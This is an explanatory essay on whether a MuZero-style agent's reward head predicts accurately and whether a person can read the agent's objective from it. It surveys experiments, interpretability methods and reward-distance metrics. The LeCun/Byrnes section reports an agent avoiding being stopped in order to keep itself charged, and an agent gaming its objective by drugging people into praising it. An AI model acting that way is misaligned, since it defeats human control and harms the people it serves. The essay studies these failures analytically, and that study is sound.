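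A neural network also generalises, so its predictions aren't arbitrary where training targets are missing. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested it on new levels. After 30 million frames, it outperformed earlier methods that had trained for 200 million. Its predictions must have carried over to the new levels to some extent, although game scores don't isolate the reward head because they also depend on the value head and the policy prior. The new levels also kept the same basic reward rules. Rewards recorded on old tasks can't determine what a new task will reward, and the additional training losses that helped on new levels helped less when Anand and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm tasks with new reward functions.

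He and colleagues tested the reward predictions more directly by adding up the predicted rewards along a sequence of actions, without using the value head, and comparing the total with the real one. The error grew as the policy that chose the actions differed more from the agent's own.

### The reward head depends on the dynamics function

If $\rho$ stands for the part of the dynamics function that predicts the reward and $d$ for the part that predicts the next latent state, the reward at the third imagined step is

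$$r^3 = \rho\big(d(d(z^0, a^1), a^2),\, a^3\big)$$

An error in the predicted reward can come from the reward head $\rho$ or the dynamics function $d$. Suppose an agent playing Pong considers leaving its paddle still, which would let the ball past and lose a point. If the dynamics function wrongly predicts a latent state in which the paddle meets the ball, the reward head may predict 0. That would be the correct reward for the predicted state but not for the plan.

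Errors in the dynamics function and the reward head can also cancel. Training pieces can start at any step of a game, so most recorded rewards serve as targets at all five depths. The same reward may come first in one piece, where the head predicts it from an encoded observation, and fifth in another, where the head predicts it from a latent state four imagined steps after an encoded observation. The loss pushes all five predictions towards the same number, but it doesn't require the five latent states to be alike. The reward head can therefore learn to predict the right reward from a misplaced latent state, provided the dynamics function misplaces that state in the same way each time.

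The reward head's output therefore has no fixed meaning apart from the network it trained with. If someone attached the head to an equivalent network that stores $1 - z$ wherever the original stores $z$, its predictions would be meaningless. The head also can't use information that the latent state leaves out. In the vase example, it could at best predict an average over the two situations. This doesn't settle whether a decoder or some other test can show what a latent state represents.

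### Scaled and clipped rewards

Rewards in Atari range from single points to thousands, which makes training on raw scores unstable. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore compress each reward before using it as a target. For a positive reward $x$, the compressed value is

$$h(x) = \sqrt{x+1} - 1 + 0.001x$$

The network outputs this value as probabilities for the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300. A target between two whole numbers has its weight split between them. A reward of 100, for example, compresses to about 9.15, so the target puts 0.85 on 9 and 0.15 on 10. To recover a reward, the agent averages the 601 numbers, weighted by their probabilities, and reverses the compression. The scale can represent rewards up to about 58,700 points, but its precision falls as rewards grow. An error of 0.1 on the compressed scale is about 0.2 points near zero and about 17 points at 10,000.

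If the reward is predictable, this procedure recovers it in points, so a person can read off the reward for each step. If the reward is unpredictable, the result is distorted. For example, if an action gives 0 or 100 points with equal probability, the average of the compressed rewards is about 4.57. Reversing the compression gives about 30 points, although the true average is 50. The same distortion occurs if the latent state merges a situation worth 0 points with one worth 100.

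The full output contains more information than the recovered number. In this example, a well-trained head puts half its weight on 0 and the other half on 9 and 10, so the 601 probabilities show both outcomes, but the search uses only the recovered number, 30. In their analysis, Grimm and colleagues replace the categorical output with a single number and a squared error, and argue that the choice is not essential to MuZero's ideas. With a squared error on uncompressed rewards, however, the best prediction would be 50.

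Unlike compression, clipping can't be reversed. In Atari, it usually limits every reward to between −1 and 1. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) clip rewards to keep the scales in the search manageable for EfficientZero, the version of MuZero that learns from about two hours of play. If a game gives 10 points for a pellet and 200 for a ghost, both become 1. The reward head can still show at which step the agent expects to score, but not how many points. Its predictions match the signal the agent trains on, but under that signal two pellets are better than one ghost, which may not be what the designer wanted.

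EfficientZero's training also treats the loss of a life as the end of the game. The agent can't collect reward after that point, so it has an incentive to protect its lives. This incentive affects the values, but losing a life needn't carry a reward of its own, so someone who read only the reward head could miss the incentive.

### Predicting a sum of rewards

Ye and colleagues also change what the head predicts. In Pong, a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but it is hard to tell from the current screen at exactly which step the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward up to each step, which Ye and colleagues call the *value prefix*:

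$$P^k = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r^k$$

Suppose the agent will lose the point at the third, fourth or fifth step, with equal probability. For a head that predicts single rewards, the best prediction at each of these steps is −0.33, which will be wrong at all three in every recorded game. Ignoring the discount, the value prefix after five steps is −1 in every case, so a head that predicts the value prefix can get it exactly right.

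Ye and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps of play from a half-trained Pong agent and trained two predictors on part of the recording, one for single rewards and one for the value prefix. The single-reward predictor had the lower error on that part, but the value-prefix predictor had a much lower error on the held-out part after five imagined steps. Although this was one game and one agent, it shows that a reward predictor with a low training loss can still predict poorly on new data from the same agent.

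Removing the value prefix from EfficientZero lowered its average score over 26 Atari games from 194% of human performance to 148%, and its median from 109% to 55%. Ye and colleagues' scores don't clearly support their argument that the value prefix matters most in games with rare rewards, such as Pong, and less in games with frequent ones, such as Qbert. Without it, the score fell from 20.1 to 16.8 in Pong, but by more than half in Qbert, from 13,782 to 6,360.

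The reward for a single step can still be recovered by subtraction:

$$r^k = \frac{P^k - P^{k-1}}{\gamma^{k-1}}$$

Training provides a target for the sum of rewards at every length from one step to five. Subtracting consecutive sums gives the reward at each step, so a head that fits every target exactly also gets each reward right. The looping model of the three-state ring, which is right only about three-step totals, would miss the one-step target. A real head doesn't fit exactly, and subtraction combines the errors of two predictions. If each sum can be off by 0.1, the difference can be off by up to 0.2, which is a lot for a reward clipped to at most 1.

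The reward recovered by subtraction can also depend on earlier steps in the plan, not just on the current latent state and action. EfficientZero computes the sum with an LSTM, which carries a memory from one step to the next, so two plans could reach the same latent state and take the same action there, yet give different rewards. The memory resets after five steps because training never unrolls further. The sixth prediction therefore starts a new sum, and subtracting the fifth from it would give a meaningless number.

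### Games with only a final result

MuZero's reward head is untrained in Go, chess and shogi, and the reward can't be recovered from the value head by subtracting the value of the next state from the value of the current one (the discount in these games is 1). This is because Schrittwieser and colleagues train the network to keep predicting the same value after the game has ended. For a player who is certain to win, the value is 1 before the last move, after it, and at every imagined step beyond the end. The difference is always 0, so the win never appears as a reward.

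## How accurate the model is on plans the agent would not normally take

The reward head has no training targets for most of the action sequences a search considers. He et al. measured how well MuZero's model predicts rewards for such sequences. They trained their own agents on three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander, without its usual randomness) and Atari Breakout.

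### How the test works

The experiments used 30 agents each for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 for Breakout, although the Breakout settings list only ten random seeds. The Breakout agents ran on EfficientZero's code without its improvements, so their reward heads predict single rewards rather than the value prefix.

From a given state, the test takes a sequence of $h$ actions, adds up the discounted rewards that the sequence earns in the real environment, and compares this with the total that the model predicts:

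$$\text{error} = \left|\, \sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1} u_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{h} \gamma^{k-1} r^k \,\right|$$

The value head plays no part in this total, so the test bears directly on the reward head and the latent states it receives.

The measure barely penalizes errors in timing. If a point arrives at the third step and the model predicts it at the second, the error is 0.003 with $\gamma = 0.997$. To evaluate a whole policy, He and colleagues average the difference over many sequences before taking the absolute value, so overestimates for some sequences can cancel underestimates for others. The predictions for single steps may therefore be worse than the reported errors suggest.

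Comparing latent states directly would be a less relevant test. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) did this for Mountain Car, a small driving task. It encoded every observation in a recorded run, then separately encoded only the first observation and unrolled the model using the same actions. The two paths through latent space drifted apart, although both should represent the same run and the same total reward. Value equivalence allows this drift, so the drift doesn't show that the predicted rewards are wrong.

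### The agent's own policy and others

The first test used the policy that collected the training data, which is how the agent behaves when it searches. The longest sequences were the same length as the training unrolls, with ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. In all three tasks, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew over longer ones. The trained models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that produced their data.

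Next, He et al. measured the model's error on every possible action sequence from each sampled state, using eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. Cart Pole has two actions and the others have four, so each state has 256 sequences in every task. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them and averaged the errors at each rank. In all three tasks, the error rose as the sequences became less likely. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic.

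A trained agent avoids sequences that drop the pole or crash the lander, and the rewards around such events may be harder to predict even with plenty of data. The ranking doesn't separate this explanation from scarce data.

Most of the 256 sequences are also ones that no sensible agent would choose. A planner most needs to recognise behaviour that is better than its current behaviour. So He and colleagues used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate on the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies, which performed better. If a model doesn't assign a higher value to a better policy, a deeper search in that model won't find it.

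The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three tasks, and the mismatch between models and policies was greater.

### Searching with and without the policy prior

To test how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran tree search in the trained models with the value head removed. At each leaf, the search took random actions inside the model and added up the predicted rewards. They ran one version with the policy prior and another with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability and so doesn't steer the search.

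| Task | Steps unrolled in training | Limit on steps in the search | Search with a uniform prior | Search with the policy prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 10 | 16 | Partly works | Beats the prior alone |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 128 | Fails completely | Beats the prior alone |
| Breakout | 5 | 32 | Fails completely | Doesn't beat the prior alone |

Even in Cart Pole, free search did much worse with the learned model than with the true one. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, guided search with the learned model beat the prior only when given enough simulations, and its gains were small compared with those from the true model.

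The search unrolled the model far past the lengths used in training, especially in Lunar Lander, which could explain part of the failure. It can't explain all of it, because the guided search in Lunar Lander had the same limit and still improved on the prior.

### The policy prior as hidden caution

He and colleagues conclude that the policy prior makes MuZero's planning conservative. The prior favours the actions the agent usually takes, for which the model predicts best. A search that follows the prior therefore stays mostly where the model is accurate, even though no part of the agent measures uncertainty. They also cite a 2020 result by Grill and colleagues, who showed that the search's visit counts approximately solve an optimisation problem that penalises departures from the prior.

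A good prior points search toward good moves, so it would help even in a perfect model. The argument for hidden caution therefore depends on the prior helping more when the model is flawed. It did in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, where removing the prior hurt search more in the learned model than in the true one, and extra simulations didn't quickly make up the loss. In Breakout, removing the prior did no more harm in the learned model than in the true one, so search without the prior may have failed there partly because of the search method.

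In Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, the model's error on the sequences that the search simulated was lower with the policy prior than with the uniform one. The visits at the root also stayed closer to the prior. This is direct evidence for the explanation, but only for one task and one early stage of training.

This kind of caution weakens as the search grows. Under MuZero's search formula, an untried action with a prior of 0.01 gets a bonus of about 0.09 when the node has 50 visits, 0.36 at 800 and 1.66 at 10,000. The last bonus is larger than any possible difference in $Q$, so by then the search will have tried the action however good the alternatives look. If the model then overrates the action, the search will return to it.

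The prior also ranks actions only against each other. Its probabilities add up to 1 in every latent state, so it still favours some actions even when the model is unreliable for all of them, and the probabilities don't reveal the problem. A low prior can mean that the agent has learned from ample experience that an action is bad. An explicit uncertainty penalty would instead lower a plan's estimated return based on the prediction's estimated uncertainty.

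### How much the search adds

If the policy prior keeps the search close to what the agent would do anyway, the search may add little once the prior is good. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested this on eight tasks in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained MuZero as usual, then had it act from the policy prior without searching. Its median score was 90.3, on a scale where an untrained agent scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

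Scores were between 88 and 100 on six of the eight tasks, 55.5 on Go with a 9 by 9 board, and 32.6 on Acrobot, in which the agent swings a double pendulum upright. In Go, MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, with search and 40% without it.

Search mattered more during training. When Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with one step of lookahead and did not use search to choose moves, the median fell to 46.7. Search during training gives the policy prior better targets and leads the agent to more useful data, so by the end of training the prior contains most of what search could add.

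He and colleagues report a larger benefit at decision time. In their three tasks, agents that searched using the value head did substantially better than their policy priors throughout training. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of search, because the agents sampled their actions and, in Lunar Lander, first raised the visit counts to a power of about 2.9. This turns a 60–40 split between two actions into 76–24, while a raw prior with the same split stays at 60–40.

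More search didn't reliably help either. When Hamrick et al. gave trained agents 625 simulations per move, instead of the 50 most had trained with, the median score fell 4.7 points below the usual level. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points. He et al. found a much wider gap between the learned and true models, but their search had no value head, so it relied on many more predicted rewards.

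The value head has the same weakness as the rest of the model. Hamrick and colleagues also tried breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. Scores collapsed even when the search used the true simulator, which left the value head as the only learned component. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with five actions, an agent that looked one step ahead and took the action with the highest value did much worse than the policy prior alone. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to larger value errors on actions the agent rarely takes. Their test used no learned dynamics or rewards, and the free search in Lunar Lander and Breakout used no value head, so search without the prior seems unreliable with either part of the model.

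These results raise the question of why MuZero needs a model at all. Jinke He and colleagues speculate that the model mainly helps the network represent values and policies, and is of limited use for finding new behaviour. Anand and colleagues are more positive about planning. In their tests on new game levels, MuZero scored higher than a Q-learning agent with the same network and code but no model. However, those levels tested the agent in new situations, not on actions its own policy would avoid.

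### Later evidence and other kinds of model

He and colleagues limit their conclusions to plain MuZero. Variants with additional training losses may generalise better, especially when data are limited. The tasks were also small and deterministic, and the latent states had only 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied more games in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*: 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Their models had a decoder, and the Atari models also had a loss that aligned imagined latent states with encoded ones. They varied the situations rather than the actions, running the final network on recorded games from the beginning and end of training. Errors in the predicted policies, values and Atari rewards generally grew as the model unrolled further. They were usually larger on the early games, which the final agent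 would no longer play. Guei and colleagues conclude that the search corrects many of these errors but that very large search trees weaken play. That weakening is expected, because the bonus for unlikely actions grows as the search gets larger.

Two papers from 2026 show that a small average reward error is a poor guide to how well an agent plans with a model. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026) compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans in latent space but, unlike plain MuZero, also learns to predict its next latent state. The reward error stayed between 0.028 and 0.091 for all five, yet planning with the 317-million-parameter model almost completely failed. The error in the model's own multi-step predictions for a chosen set of functions ranged from 0.28 to 2.62 and was highest for that model. This error ranked the five models almost perfectly by their returns,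 though five is a small sample. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) also reports nearly constant reward errors across models whose planning results varied widely.

How much a model's errors harm planning depends on what the model gets wrong as well as on the size of the errors. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built models of a small grid world in which the agent fetches a key and opens a door. These models predict the actual state, not a latent one, and the planner uses the true reward. Planning with two models whose total errors differed by 1% reached the goal in 97% of attempts with the first and 37% with the second. The first model had errors only in details that didn't affect the task, while the second also misplaced things such as the agent and the key. By the same reasoning, a reward error in MuZero does harm only if it changes which action the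 search selects, so the error measurements alone couldn't have shown that free search would fail.

The most favourable recent result comes from *VPFlow* (2026), which trains a model on a fixed dataset to predict the value of reaching a goal. Over 16 imagined steps, the model's latent states drifted further from the encoded states than did those of a model trained to match the encoded states, but its value errors were smaller and it planned well. However, the comparison used episodes in which the agent had chosen a plan and reached the goal, so it did not test how the model would rate plans the agent wouldn't choose.

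## Whether a person can read the agent's objective from the reward head

Suppose the owner of the robot in the vase example wants to know, before taking it to a new house, whether it will break things to save time. Watching it in the old house may not be enough to find out. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) gives an example with three outcomes, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and nobody notices the mistake. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. Reading the objective directly could reveal the mistake in advance, and in a MuZero-style agent the reward head is the natural place to look.

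### What a readable objective requires

The owner first has to know which situation a prediction is about. She can interpret a predicted reward of −0.4 only if she knows it is for breaking the vase. The prediction must also be accurate beyond the training data, because she is asking about a house the robot has never seen. Finally, the robot's choices must depend on the reward head. If the robot would act the same way without it, she can't use the predictions to tell how the robot will behave, even if they are accurate and readable.

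Several properties of the reward head could help a person read the agent's objective from it. It outputs a single number, separate from the other predictions, and it is trained on rewards the environment actually gave, whereas the value head's targets include the agent's own estimates. The search adds the predicted rewards into its estimate for every path it simulates, so they affect the decision through a known formula. A person can also get the head's predictions for any imagined path, including one that would be dangerous to try, by encoding an observation, choosing actions and unrolling the model.

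In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give a more general reason to study rewards instead of policies: objectives may be much simpler than the means of achieving them. They borrow an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict which turns a friend will take while driving to the airport, but can predict that the friend will get there. Michaud and colleagues expect this gap in complexity to widen as agents become more capable.

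"Get to the airport" is a short description of an objective only because the listener already knows what an airport is. In MuZero, the encoder and dynamics function have to supply that knowledge. In Atari, they pass the reward head 9,216 numbers with no assigned meanings. MuZero also computes the value and policy prior from these numbers, so a pattern in them may have nothing to do with reward.

The other two requirements are also in doubt. Prediction errors grow on action sequences that the agent would seldom choose. The agent's choices may also depend little on predicted rewards, since in most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues tried, trained agents did nearly as well using the policy prior alone. In Go, chess and shogi, the agent plays superbly with an untrained reward head, so reading that head would not reveal the agent's objective.

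### Turning latent states into pictures

One way to make the inputs readable is to add a decoder like the one in Dreamer. Guei and colleagues trained one together with MuZero by adding two terms to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The decoder term compares decoded observations with real ones, for encoded states and for states up to five imagined steps ahead. The consistency term pulls imagined latent states towards encoded ones. Training for Go and Gomoku used a decoder weight of 1 and no consistency term. Atari screens are harder to reconstruct, so training for Atari used a decoder weight of 25 and a consistency weight of 1.

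In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for a few imagined steps and were blurry by the twentieth. Even when Guei and colleagues unrolled the model from the first move of a recorded game to the last, the decoded boards matched the real ones fairly well, apart from some misplaced stones. In Atari, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones for about five steps, the length of the training unrolls, and then got much worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't reproduce the ball even from states encoded directly from the screen.

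The agent still averaged about 359 points in Breakout, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball. The latent state therefore probably contains the ball's position, even though the decoded image omits it. A ball covers only a few pixels of a 96 by 96 image, so omitting it adds little to the reconstruction error. But the ball largely determines the reward, and someone who relied on the decoded image would think that the agent had lost track of it.

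Guei and colleagues also decoded the nodes of one search tree in Gomoku. Legal positions came out clearly, but positions that followed impossible moves, such as a stone on an occupied point or a move after the end of the game, were blurry. A blurry picture may therefore be a rough sign that the search has moved beyond positions like those the model was trained on. In one branch, White completes a row of five after Black has already won, and the value head keeps predicting a win for Black. The final board has two winning rows and doesn't show which came first, so the latent state seems to carry information about the result that the picture lacks. Across 500 recorded games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten imagined steps past the end of the game.

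These experiments also help explain how the agent can play well with a flawed model. The search averages many predicted values, so Guei and colleagues compared averages over 1, 15 and 30 successive imagined states with averages over the corresponding states encoded from real observations. In Go, averaging greatly reduced the error, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, which suggests that the predicted values were consistently too high or too low.

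In theory, the search still converges on the best action if the average error for each action shrinks to zero as the search grows. An error that consistently favours one action doesn't shrink this way. In practice, more simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse after thousands of simulations. Someone inspecting the agent may therefore find errors in a single imagined path that have little effect on the final decision.

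*Visualizing MuZero Models* used a method that needs no decoder. In Mountain Car the true state is two numbers, the car's position and its speed, and the agents' latent states had only four or eight numbers. The researchers encoded a grid covering the whole range of positions and speeds, then projected the resulting latent states into three dimensions. The grid appeared as a bent and stretched sheet, so the model had recovered much of the true state from rewards alone. States with similar values lay close together. Some neighbouring states on the grid ended up far apart, because the car can't get directly from one to the other.

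The researchers also "blindfolded" their agents, letting them see the real state only at intervals. All of them still solved the task when they saw it every tenth step. One agent, trained with a consistency loss, solved it seeing the state only every 200 steps, although this result comes from one training run. The test shows that the imagined states contained what the agents needed to act, regardless of how they looked to a person. The pictures were readable because the task has just two variables and the researchers could encode every combination. They acknowledge that mapping an Atari agent's latent space into three dimensions would make little sense.

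### How a decoder changes the agent

A decoder trained with the agent changes the latent states it is meant to reveal, because its loss also adjusts the encoder and the dynamics function. Plain MuZero can give an intact vase and a broken one the same latent state without raising its loss. With a decoder, merging them raises the loss, because one latent state can't produce two different pictures. If the owner sees the vase in a decoded picture, the latent state may represent it only because the agent was trained with the decoder. She can therefore learn little from the picture about an agent trained without a decoder.

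Guei and colleagues compared agents trained with and without a decoder. They scored the board games by Elo rating, setting the agent without a decoder at 1,000, and the Atari games by average return.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (9 by 9) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 358.9 | 383.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

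They conclude that the decoder doesn't significantly affect play overall. But their other tests show that agents with similar scores can have different latent states. In Breakout, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong when the decoder's weight was 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The consistency loss also made them clearer. Scores showed no clear trend across these settings, so an agent's readability depends on training choices that a person can't infer from its play.

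The owner could instead train a decoder on a finished agent's latent states without changing the agent. But if the agent represents the two vase situations with the same latent state and most training images show the vase intact, the decoder will tend to draw an intact vase in both cases. Even a correct picture would show only that the latent state contains the information, and the reward head might not use it.

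### Methods for learned reward functions

Researchers who train reward functions from human feedback face an easier version of this problem, because their reward functions usually take observations as input. Michaud and colleagues examined reward networks of this kind with three methods. *Gradient saliency* measures how much the predicted reward changes with each pixel, and *occlusion maps* measure how much it changes when a region of the image is blurred. The third method is to feed the network hand-made inputs and look at the output. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks directly on the true reward, using transitions from an expert's play, so the training resembled that of MuZero's reward head.

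In one task, an agent on an 11 by 11 grid gets a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal block, which it then covers. The network's input was the grid before and after each move. The correct rule needs both, because only the earlier grid shows where the goal was, but the saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the later one. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to predict 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. They confirmed this with hand-made inputs. The network predicted about 1 for a grid without any goal, and about 0 when the agent reached one of two goals.

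A policy trained on this wrong rule did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new version of the task with two goals, so the agent's behaviour did not reveal the danger that inspection did. Michaud and colleagues point out that the policy would fail if the grid contained an object that removes the goal blocks, because the agent would go to that object instead.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display, which changes in the frame when the reward arrives. MuZero's reward head can't use this shortcut because it has to predict the reward before the next frame exists, but it can still learn other accidental cues.

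Applied to the reward head directly, gradient saliency would rate the importance of 9,216 unnamed numbers. To get a map of the screen, one has to carry the gradient back through the dynamics function and the encoder:

$$\frac{\partial r^k}{\partial o} = \frac{\partial r^k}{\partial z^{k-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial z^{k-1}}{\partial z^{k-2}} \cdots \frac{\partial z^0}{\partial o}$$

This would show which parts of the current screen affect the reward predicted $k$ steps ahead, but not which component of the model is responsible. A region might be highlighted because the dynamics function uses it to predict where the ball will go, rather than because the reward head attaches a reward to anything there.

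Hand-made inputs seem more practical. The owner could erase the vase from a camera image, encode the edited image and compare the predicted rewards for the original and edited images along the same plan. Changing the latent state directly is riskier, because the altered vector may be one that neither the encoder nor the dynamics function would ever produce. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a critique of saliency maps for game-playing agents, raises a similar concern about images, warning that altering one can produce an input on which the network's function may not be well defined.

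Another option is to build the reward function in a readable form from the start, such as a decision tree, though *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can hurt performance. If the tree branched on latent numbers, it would be no easier to read than the network it replaced.

Michaud and colleagues also found that their methods can't be used to identify which changes in predicted reward matter for behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes all the outputs but no decisions, while a small change that swaps the ranking of the best and second-best outcomes can alter what the agent does.

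### Comparing the reward head with a known reward

Comparing two reward functions number by number can also mislead a person. Adding the term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, is called *potential shaping*. It shifts the value of every policy in a given state by the same amount, so it never affects which policy is best. In the earlier example, state A gives a reward of 0 and leads to B, and B gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 5$, shaping changes the rewards to 4.5 at A and 0.5 at B. A person reading these numbers would think that the agent cares mostly about leaving A.

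Gleave and colleagues designed a distance between reward functions, EPIC, that ignores potential shaping and changes of scale. It first puts each reward function into a standard form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \mu(s) + \gamma\left(\mu(s') - \bar\mu\right)$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the average reward for going from $s$ to a randomly drawn state by a randomly drawn action, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of $\mu$ over randomly drawn states. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. If the sample covers the transitions that both optimal policies make, a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent loses by optimising one reward instead of the other. The bound contains the factor $16/(1-\gamma)$, however, which is over 5,000 with MuZero's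 Atari discount, so the distance would have to be tiny.

EPIC pairs states at random, which is a problem for learned rewards. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that these pairs can include impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, for which a trained network's output is likely to be arbitrary. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to stay close to transitions that can happen.

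This objection applies less to MuZero's reward head, which takes only a latent state and an action as input. One could encode real observations, read off the predicted reward for every action, and compute EPIC against the true reward from a simulator. But this would test only the first predicted step. EPIC needs a single reward for each transition, and deeper in a plan the same real situation can have different latent states depending on how many steps ahead the model has predicted. The reward head may predict a different reward for each of them.

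Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, show why ordinary prediction error isn't enough. A reward function that gives 0.01 for finishing a task and one that gives −0.01 are numerically close, but they favour opposite behaviour. In STARC, one way to standardise a reward is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

where $S'$ is the next state that the environment produces. The result is how much better an action is, under the reward $R$, than what the policy $\pi$ does on average. STARC then rescales the two standardised rewards to the same size and measures the difference. In finite environments, this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss over all pairs of policies. Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, show that EPIC gives neither for the same measure of loss.

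The formula requires the value function of the reward being tested. MuZero's value head is unsuitable because its training targets contain real rewards. One would have to compute a new value function from the reward head's predictions, using trusted transitions. STARC's guarantee also holds only for the environment used in the calculation, whereas EPIC is meant to remain valid when the environment changes, such as when the robot moves to a new house.

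All these distances require a second reward function. For Atari, the designers can use the game's own reward, which they have as a program. If the distance were small, a person could read the program instead of the reward head. When nobody can write the reward down, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions learned in different ways, because several that agree are more likely to be right.

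### Changing the reward head and watching the plan

The most direct test of whether the agent's choices depend on the reward head is to change only that head and see whether the plans change accordingly. In the vase example, lowering the predicted reward for breaking the vase by 0.4 makes the detour the better route, so a search that relies on the reward head should switch to it.

If it doesn't switch, the latent state may not distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, so the edit can't be aimed at the right situation. The vase may also be ten steps away while the search looks only five steps ahead. The value head then estimates the rewards after the fifth step, and its estimate still reflects the old rewards. Or the policy prior may give the detour a probability of 0.01, so a search with 50 simulations never tries it.

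One could separate these explanations by repeating the test with longer simulated paths in place of the value head and equal prior probabilities for all actions. If the plans change only under these conditions, the reward head guides the modified search but not the agent that people would actually use. One would also have to pause training during the test, because further training on the old rewards would undo the edit.

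Among the studies of MuZero described so far, the search that He and colleagues ran without the value head or the policy prior comes closest to this test. That search failed in Lunar Lander and Breakout, but it may have failed because the reward head's predictions were wrong, not because it didn't use them. Only an edit with a known direction can distinguish these explanations, because it tests whether the plan moves in that direction, regardless of the agent's score.

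### An objective built as a separate module

In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed an architecture in which designers write part of the objective by hand. *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes his description at length and criticises it. A module called the *intrinsic cost* computes a single number, the agent's current "discomfort", from the present state of the world or one that the world model predicts. The agent acts to keep this cost low over the long run. LeCun wants the module to be immutable, so that learning can't lead the agent towards bad behaviour. Its terms might include pain, hunger, curiosity and social drives such as discomfort at human pain.

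Some terms in the intrinsic cost would be easier to read than MuZero's reward head. A cost for low battery charge has a clear meaning that stays the same in a new house. The agent's choices should also depend on the intrinsic cost by design, although the architecture includes a trainable critic that predicts future costs, much as the value head predicts future rewards. If the critic is wrong, the agent may act on its error even if every term in the intrinsic cost is readable.

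Byrnes argues that a separate module helps only if designers know what to put in it. Hunger, pain and curiosity could work against human control, since an agent driven to avoid a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. He doubts that anyone knows how to code the social drives. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses that designers would train a network on video frames that people have labeled for signs such as joy, praise or pain, then freeze it inside the module.

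The frozen network would have to judge scenes very different from the labelled ones. Byrnes imagines an agent that gets excellent scores by keeping people on a permanent heroin drip, so that they praise it constantly and show no pain. The critic would also have to generalise from the costs the agent has encountered to the costs of plans it has never tried. His argument is theoretical, and the labelled-video design is his own guess. But his point about generalisation applies to any learned objective, including MuZero's reward head, and freezing a network doesn't make it accurate in new situations. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address these problems.

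A fixed cost module also has a problem that the reward head doesn't. According to the passages Byrnes quotes, the intrinsic cost takes its input from the perception module. If that module keeps learning after the designers have fixed the cost, the same input numbers can come to represent different situations, and the cost will respond to the wrong things. The designers could freeze the perception module too. They could instead restrict the cost to direct measurements such as battery charge, but then the cost couldn't include something like human pain, which no sensor measures.

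## How planning exploits errors in predicted reward and value

A model's predictions can be right on average and still be too high for the plan the agent chooses. The agent compares many plans and favours those with the highest predicted returns, which may be high because the plans are good or because the model overestimates their returns. Choosing a plan because the model overestimates its return is called *model exploitation*.

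### Selecting the largest error

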